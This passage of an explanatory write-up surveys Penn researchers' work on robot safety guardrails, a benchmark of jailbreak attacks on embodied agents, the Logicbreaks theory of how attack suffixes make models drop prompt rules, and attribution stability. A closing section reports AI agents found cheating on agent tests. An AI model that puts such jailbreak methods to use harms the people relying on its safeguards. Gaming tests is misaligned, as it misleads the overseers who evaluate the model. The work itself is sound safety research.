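On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, CORE got 86.6% of 30 trials right, and most of its errors came from misplacing or failing to detect hazards. The vision-language model is also slow, taking about four seconds per image, and in some of the simulated failures it identified the hazard too late. The researchers didn't test CORE against jailbreaks. In the unsafe trials, they gave the robot a destination that would lead it into a prohibited area.

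### The argument for layers

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) made the general case for this kind of work in *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics* in April. According to Penn Engineering, their starting point is that a chatbot can usually treat a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, as dangerous in any setting, while the safety of a robot's movement depends on what is nearby. For example, a robot can safely pour hot water into a mug, but the same movement would be harmful if someone's hand were under the water.

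I think the contrast is somewhat overstated, because context matters for chatbots too. Either a nurse or a poisoner could ask about the lethal dose of a drug. But a chatbot's context is mostly in the conversation, whereas a robot also has to notice its physical surroundings, such as the hand.

The researchers recommend three kinds of protection: explicit written rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's operation, and training data that teaches the model which actions are safe in which situations. The third resembles Safety Pretraining. Robey had already taken a similar view of chatbots, telling *MIT Technology Review* in early 2025 that the best approach would be to surround a model with several overlapping defenses. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), an outside group, also argued for modular guardrails in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled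 Robots in the Real World*.

Fazl Barez of Oxford, who co-wrote the *Science Robotics* article, set a stricter standard in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), calling for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. RoboGuard and CORE only partly meet this standard, because their final checks don't rely on an AI model's judgment but the rules those checks enforce do.

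In October 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues published the best independent test so far, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They tried six guardrails, one at a time, on a simulated household robot, using 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones disguised with five kinds of jailbreak, including RoboPAIR. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight language model, as the robot's planner. For Llama Guard and EMBGuard, it shows the version that reads only the user's instruction.

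| Guardrail | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | none |
| RoboSafe | 15.1% | 74.9% |
| EMBGuard | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| RoboGuard | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| MADRA | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| AgentSpec | 31.6% | 3.7% |

RoboGuard's false alarm rate stayed low on a much larger set of safe tasks than the original ten. But it prevented only a little under half of the harm, and about half when GPT-4o was the planner (from 47.7% to 23.9%), compared with almost all of it in its developers' tests. The two tests differ in many ways, so it's hard to say why. One likely reason is that the household tasks involved dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, while the original tests mostly concerned where a robot went and what it looked for. RoboGuard also made safe tasks take 2.8 times as long with GPT-4o and 15 times as long with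 DeepSeek.

Wang and colleagues also report that 92.7% of attacks on the DeepSeek robot "bypassed" RoboGuard, meaning that it never intervened. This doesn't fit the harm figures, because intervening in only 7.3% of cases couldn't have reduced harm by 18 percentage points. Their explanation is that RoboGuard can make the planner revise its plan, so the bypass figure probably includes cases in which it did so.

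The benchmark supports the claim that one guardrail isn't enough. RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but with GPT-4o it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. Wang and colleagues tested each guardrail alone, so they didn't show that layering guardrails works better.

A rough calculation suggests that they could. Llama Guard left 42% of the original harm and RoboGuard left 57%. If their failures were independent, using both would leave about 24%, cutting the rate of harm from 41.9% to about 10%. Together they would block about 6% of safe instructions. Both figures would be better than RoboSafe's. However, the 10% is probably optimistic, because both guardrails depend on language models and may miss the same dangers. The robot would also be at least as slow as with RoboGuard alone.

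The results on context fit less well with the *Science Robotics* argument. Llama Guard and EMBGuard became worse at preventing harm, with either planner, when they were also given the robot's camera image, even though the image should help them judge whether an action is dangerous in that particular room. For Llama Guard in the table, harm rose from 17.7% to 24.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images mostly show ordinary household objects, which may make a dangerous instruction seem harmless. Robot safety can still depend on context, but a guardrail needs a better way to use it than receiving a picture. CORE's method of turning images into explicit rules may be one, but the benchmark's six guardrails did not include it.

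## Anton Xue, Patrick Chao and other students since 2024

While Robey built defenses, Xue worked on a theory of why jailbreaks succeed and on guarantees for explanations of a model's predictions. He finished his doctorate at Penn and is now a postdoc at the University of Texas at Austin. Chao probably went to OpenAI, though the evidence is indirect.

### Logicbreaks

Developers often use a chatbot's prompt to give it rules, such as "refuse if the user asks about building bombs". *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) studies how an attacker can make a model break such rules. It models rule-following with Horn logic, in which every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". Xue and Avishree Khare shared first authorship, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

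The main example comes from the video game Minecraft, where players make items out of other items. Suppose a player has a sheep and a log, and there are four rules:

- If you have a sheep, you can make wool.
- If you have wool, you can make string.
- If you have a log, you can make a stick.
- If you have string and a stick, you can make a fishing rod.

You can find everything the player can make by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the results to the list, and repeating until nothing new appears.

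| Round | Items on the list |
|---|---|
| Start | sheep, log |
| 1 | sheep, log, wool, stick |
| 2 | sheep, log, wool, stick, string |
| 3 | sheep, log, wool, stick, string, fishing rod |

The stick is ready after round 1, but the fishing rod can't be made until the string is ready. After round 3, the rules add nothing more.

Correct inference has three properties, and each class of attack violates one of them.

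| Property | Meaning | Attack that violates it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Nothing drops off the list | Fact amnesia | The model forgets the sheep |
| Maximality | The model applies every rule whose conditions hold | Rule suppression | The model has wool but never makes string, so it never gets a fishing rod |
| Soundness | Every new item comes from a rule whose conditions hold | State coercion | The model lists a fishing rod in round 1 |

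Xue and Khare's team proved that the correct sequence of steps, and no other, has all three properties, so any mistake violates at least one. An attack that makes a chatbot ignore its instruction about bombs is closest to rule suppression.

They also proved that a tiny one-layer transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) can follow such rules perfectly on ordinary inputs, up to some maximum length. But for each of the three attacks, an attacker can add something to the end of the input that makes this same network fail.

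With minor changes, the fact amnesia and rule suppression attacks also worked on small models that had learned the task from examples, but state coercion failed. When the researchers searched for new attacks on the learned models, all three kinds worked. Success rates were at least 99% for fact amnesia and rule suppression and between 57% and 77% for state coercion.

For a test in ordinary English, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Minecraft recipes and attacked it with a version of GCG. This time state coercion did best, succeeding in all 100 attempts on each of three versions of the task. Fact amnesia succeeded 14% to 21% of the time and rule suppression 11% to 29%. Strict scoring explains some of the difference, because a suppression attack only counted if the rest of the answer was also as expected. When the team checked only that the targeted steps were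 missing, the rates rose to 37% to 45% for fact amnesia and 21% to 46% for rule suppression.

The theory also predicts that an attack can suppress a rule by drawing the model's attention away from it. Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes the next word. In successful attacks on GPT-2, the weight on the suppressed rule fell in almost every layer, in one case from 0.97 to 0.08. Llama-3-8B, a larger model, showed a similar but weaker pattern on 15 handwritten examples. In the layer where the weight on the rule had been highest, it fell from 0.98 to 0.44.

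Another prediction concerned GCG's gibberish strings, which often included words from the answer the attacker wanted. Replacing those words with "and" cut the success rate of state coercion from 100% to between 2% and 10%. This fits the earlier finding that Vicuna often paraphrased GCG's strings into readable instructions.

Xue and colleagues acknowledged that the connection to large models is only a correlation. Attention to a rule could fall during a successful attack without causing the attack to succeed, and they did not test this by restoring the attention. They also studied only rules written in the prompt. I think this is the more serious limitation, because PAIR and GCG usually target refusals that come from the model's training, and it isn't obvious that a model stores those as separate rules that an attacker could suppress one at a time.

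### Guarantees for explanations

Xue's other main project at Penn concerned feature attributions, which are explanations that identify the parts of an input a model's prediction depended on. These explanations can be fragile. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which an image classifier correctly labeled a photo of a goldfish when given only the quarter of the image that the attribution highlighted, but labeled it an axolotl when one more patch was added.

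The three researchers call an explanation stable if adding more of the input never changes the prediction. Checking this directly is impractical. If an explanation highlights 16 of an image's 64 patches, there are $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) ways to add some of the others.

Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS), runs the classifier on many copies of the image. In each copy, it keeps each patch with probability $\lambda$ and blanks it otherwise, then averages the classifier's outputs. An added patch is visible in only a fraction $\lambda$ of the copies, so it can't change the average probability of any label by more than $\lambda$. This is a Lipschitz bound, like those in Xue's earlier work, but the smoothing sets it in advance, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

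At worst, each added patch lowers the top label's probability by $\lambda$ and raises the runner-up's by $\lambda$. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to survive up to

$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

added patches, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two labels when the smoothed classifier sees only the highlighted patches.

Suppose these probabilities are 0.8 for "goldfish" and 0.1 for "axolotl", and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Then $r = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4$, so the explanation is guaranteed to hold when any one patch is added, but not when two are. Since the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, the guarantee can never cover more than two added patches when $\lambda$ is 1/4, and it can't cover any when $\lambda$ is above 1/2.

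Lowering $\lambda$ strengthens the guarantee but hides more of the image. With 16 highlighted patches and a $\lambda$ of 1/4, the classifier sees only about four of them at a time. Lowering $\lambda$ also reduced accuracy, especially for ResNet50, an older type of image classifier. The guarantee is also very conservative. When the researchers searched for added patches that would change a prediction, the prediction often stayed the same even with additions of up to half the image.

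Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, asked an easier question: how often does the prediction survive if the added patches are random? They call this probability the stability rate, and anyone can estimate it by trying $N$ random additions of up to $r$ patches and counting how many leave the prediction unchanged. For the estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

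$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, this gives 738 tries. If the prediction stays the same in 664 of them, or 90%, the true rate is between 85% and 95%, with 95% confidence. The number of tries doesn't depend on the size of the image or on $r$, and the method works on the original classifier, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

However, an explanation with a high stability rate can still fail in the worst case. In the image tests, each picture had 196 patches and the explanation highlighted 49. There are 10,879 ways to add zero, one or two of the other 147 patches to the explanation. If exactly one of those changes the prediction, 738 random tries have only about a 7% chance of finding it. This hardly matters to a doctor who wants to know whether an explanation is generally reliable, but it matters a lot for adversarial robustness, which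 assumes that someone is looking for the bad combination.

Jin and colleagues describe their guarantees as stronger than those of MuS, which is a little misleading. Their guarantees do remain informative when many more patches are added, but they cover only most of the possible additions, whereas MuS covers every one up to its limit.

The 2025 paper still found smoothing useful, since keeping each patch with a probability of at least one half generally made explanations more stable with little loss of accuracy. In a simplified setting, Jin and colleagues proved that smoothing multiplies the gap between 100% and a lower bound on the stability rate by $\lambda$. At a $\lambda$ of 0.5, for example, a bound of 80% becomes 90%. They also compared the stability of popular attribution methods. LIME and SHAP gave more stable explanations than gradient-based methods on images, but the methods were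 hard to tell apart on short social media posts.

### Xue at UT Austin

Xue's postdoc is at UT Austin's Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning. In January 2026, Xue listed three recent interests on his website:

- writing code with discrete diffusion models, which typically refine a whole passage over several steps instead of producing it one word at a time
- proving theorems in research mathematics
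- checking the reasoning of language models, and improving it by using more computation when they answer

The first two partly return to older interests. Xue researched program analysis as an undergraduate at Yale, and in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on a compiler that certifies its own output. His January publication list did not yet include any work on diffusion models for code or theorem proving in mathematics.

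The third interest is already the subject of a paper, *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, which appeared at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. Weiqiu You, another of Wong's doctoral students, was the first author and Xue the second. Soundness is also one of the three properties in Logicbreaks, where the attacks made a model draw conclusions that didn't follow.

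Xue has also kept publishing with Wong. ML Anthology's page *Xue, Anton* lists a 2026 paper by Xue, Wong and Shailesh Sridhar on correcting a bias in feature attributions. Logicbreaks is the only paper on Xue's own list of papers that is mainly about jailbreaks.

### Patrick Chao

Chao seems to have graduated in 2024. The Penn statistics dissertation *Adversarial Robustness for Estimation and Alignment* (2024) is almost certainly his. Its abstract covers his result on averages under drifting data, black-box jailbreaks of language models, and JailbreakBench.

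The dissertation also includes automated attacks on text-to-image models. Chao had worked on this problem in 2023 with Natalie Maus, Jacob Gardner and Wong in *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models*, which, like PAIR, presents a black-box attack.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that Patrick Chao works at OpenAI, though no employer's page describes his current job. Wharton's *Career Placement* page lists OpenAI as one of three destinations for its 2024 statistics graduates, but doesn't name the students. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) lists a Patrick Chao among its authors, all under OpenAI. An online bibliography, *Patrick Chao*, attributes both GDPval and the PAIR paper to the same person. Such bibliographies sometimes merge people who share a name, so the match is likely but not certain.

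GDPval tests how well AI models do ordinary professional work, which has little to do with jailbreaks. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and people with an average of 14 years' experience helped create them. In October 2025, the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. If this is the same Chao, he has moved from measuring how models fail under attack to measuring how useful they are, at least for this project, though one paper with 19 authors can't show what he mostly works on.

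### Other students

Adam Stein, whom Wong advises with Mayur Naik, works on a newer security problem, detecting misbehavior by AI agents. These agents take many actions with little supervision, and a person reading the record of a single task can miss misbehavior that is clearer across many tasks. Stein and his collaborators developed a way to search large collections of these records for safety violations, and they found widespread cheating on popular tests of agents. Jailbreak researchers mostly study whether an outsider can make a model misbehave, but an agent can also cheat on a test without any attacker. In May 2025, Wong expected Stein to finish his doctorate in spring 2026 (Wong, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025).

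Wong and Hassani advise Davis Brown, who is expected to complete his doctorate in 2029. He is first author on *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, a 2025 preprint on testing models.

The ASSET Center's alumni page also lists Ramneet Kaur and Yahan Yang. Kaur received her doctorate in computer science in 2023 and is an advanced computer scientist at SRI, a research institute. Yang, who was also in the 2023 Amazon group, received hers in electrical and systems engineering in 2026, and the page lists no job for her.
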